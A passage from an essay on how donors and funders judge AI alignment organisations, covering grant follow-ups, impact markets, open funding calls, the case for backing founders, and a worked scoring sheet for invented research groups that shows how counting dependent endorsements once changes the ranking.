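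Sempere kept most of his individual verdicts private, though he showed them to some members of the fund, because he worried that a mistaken public review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. That policy is humane for a grant to one person but less persuasive for an institute that asks the public for millions. Donors also can't use a private review to correct their opinion of a founder.

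Some funders check their own grants. Putera, in *Mo Putera's Quick takes* (2023 onwards), praised the blogger Scott Alexander for publishing follow-ups on his grants program one and three years after making the awards. The two rounds had cost about $3 million. A funder has an interest in finding that its grants went well, so outside checks are better. The charity Giving What We Can (GWWC, 2025) does outside checks of charity evaluators such as GiveWell, and someone could do the same for alignment funders.

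A more radical version pays for results afterwards. *The Survival and Flourishing Fund*, a page about such a market, gives the example of two investors who pay for a project in advance and own the credit for it. If the project succeeds, a charity buys the credit from them for $75,000, and each makes a 50 percent profit. The investors may still back a project because of a famous founder, but they lose money if the project fails. The charity pays only once it can see the work. This suits a campaign to pass a law better than theoretical work on future machines, whose value might take decades to become clear.

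### Open calls

Methods like these help only groups that a funder has heard of. In an open call, anyone can apply, and experts assess the proposals.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched a large call for funding applications, the Alignment Project, in July 2025. Applicants first sent an expression of interest. Shortlisted teams then had four weeks to develop a full application with help from a research sponsor (UK AI Security Institute, *The Alignment Project*, 2025). Griffin's *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (2026) reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. In February 2026 the institute announced its first 60 grants, to projects in eight countries, from a fund of about £27 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* also announced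 a second round.

Open Philanthropy ran a similar call earlier in 2025. It listed 21 areas of technical safety research, planned to spend about $40 million, and asked applicants to begin with a short expression of interest.

These calls reduce the advantage of knowing the funder's staff. The sponsors in the British scheme should also help good mathematicians who don't know what alignment researchers care about. However, a sponsor who has spent four weeks improving a proposal is no longer an independent judge of it. Open calls don't remove the influence of prestige, because the experts can see who is applying. LawZero was among the winners, which may reflect the quality of its proposal, Bengio's reputation, or both. The British fund's backers also include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and these companies may prefer some kinds of safety research to others.

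Another problem is the number of poor applications. In *Some ways I think about evaluating grant applications*, an experienced evaluator recommends quickly rejecting incomplete and machine-written applications, and suggests a rule of thumb that nearly everyone qualified for a research grant will have a doctorate and a research post, or be studying for a doctorate. Yudkowsky, who never went to university, would have failed that test. The evaluator warns against being unfair to people with unusual backgrounds, but anyone sorting hundreds of applications needs shortcuts, and credentials are an easy one.

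### The case for backing people

The strictest versions of these methods would make a funder ignore who the applicant is, but there are good reasons to consider identity. A new group has no output to judge, and its research plan will probably change within a year, while its leader's ability will last longer. The evaluator just mentioned gives extra credit to applicants they know and trust, arguing that this personal knowledge is very strong evidence compared with what they can learn from a stranger's application in a short time.

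There is some evidence from biology that funding people rather than projects can work. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists who relied on ordinary project grants. The institute funds people for years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. Its scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate, and also more papers that hardly anyone cited.

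Output tests can also reject the research that matters most. Suppose that only 30 percent of the theoretical programs that will eventually succeed have anything to show after two years. A funder who then drops every program with nothing to show will cut off 70 percent of the future successes. If 30 percent of the programs that will fail also have something to show by then, the test doesn't help the funder tell the two kinds apart. Katalin Karikó's university demoted her in 1995 after she repeatedly failed to win grants for her work on messenger RNA. She shared a Nobel Prize in 2023 for that work, which had made the main Covid vaccines possible.

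I would be wary of using Karikó's story to defend deference to founders, though.

She was obscure, so a funder who relied on reputation would have turned her down too. The evaluator's argument is also about personal knowledge, which a donor who has only read a founder's essays doesn't have. The Hughes institute chose scientists for their laboratory achievements, so its success supports trusting people whose past work resembles what they propose to do.

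Backing people is easiest to justify for small early grants, where a mistake costs little. It is harder to justify when good groups are competing for the same money, because a group with an inflated reputation can take a grant from a better one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has been a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund three times, recalls in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he struggled to find worthy applicants in 2021. By 2025 there were more good ones than the fund could support.

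### A scoring sheet

A small donor can't run an S-process, but she can assess different kinds of evidence separately. For example, an invented group called the Halden Institute has a famous founder and four endorsements. The donor gives it a 10 percent chance of doing valuable research before she looks at any evidence, and uses likelihood ratios as in the earlier example.

She should ask what each endorser read and whom they talked to before deciding. Some endorsers know things she doesn't. In *Thoughts on my donation process*, a donor who was trying to defer less than usual was still 99 percent sure that large funders had private information about certain groups. Here, only the large funder has examined any research, and it read papers that the outside reviewers didn't see.

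| Evidence | What the donor found | Every endorsement counted | Dependent endorsements counted once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder's reputation | Admired essays, a few early theorems | ×2 | ×2 |
| Large funder | Its staff read two unpublished papers | ×1.5 | ×1.5 |
| Second foundation | Copied the large funder | ×1.5 | ×1 |
| Senior researcher | Trusts the large funder's review | ×1.5 | ×1 |
| Blogger | Cites the other three | ×1.5 | ×1 |
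| Reviewed output | Outside reviewers were unimpressed | ×0.5 | ×0.5 |
| **Chance that the research is valuable** | | **36%** | **14%** |

She is also considering two other groups of the same size and cost. Birch has an unknown founder, one independent endorsement and good reviews. Corin has a founder as well known as Halden's but is too new to have endorsements or results.

| Group | Reputation | Endorsements | Reviewed output | Every endorsement counted | Dependent endorsements counted once |
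|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halden | ×2 | ×5.1 or ×1.5 | ×0.5 | 36% (first) | 14% (third) |
| Birch | ×1 | ×1.5 | ×2 | 25% (second) | 25% (first) |
| Corin | ×2 | None | None yet | 18% (third) | 18% (second) |

Halden falls from first place to last, although the donor hasn't changed her opinion of its founder or its papers. It ends up below Corin because its poor reviews outweigh its one informative endorsement.

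She can also see from the separate lines which correction matters most. If she had removed the founder's reputation but still counted all four endorsements, Halden would have dropped only to 22 percent.
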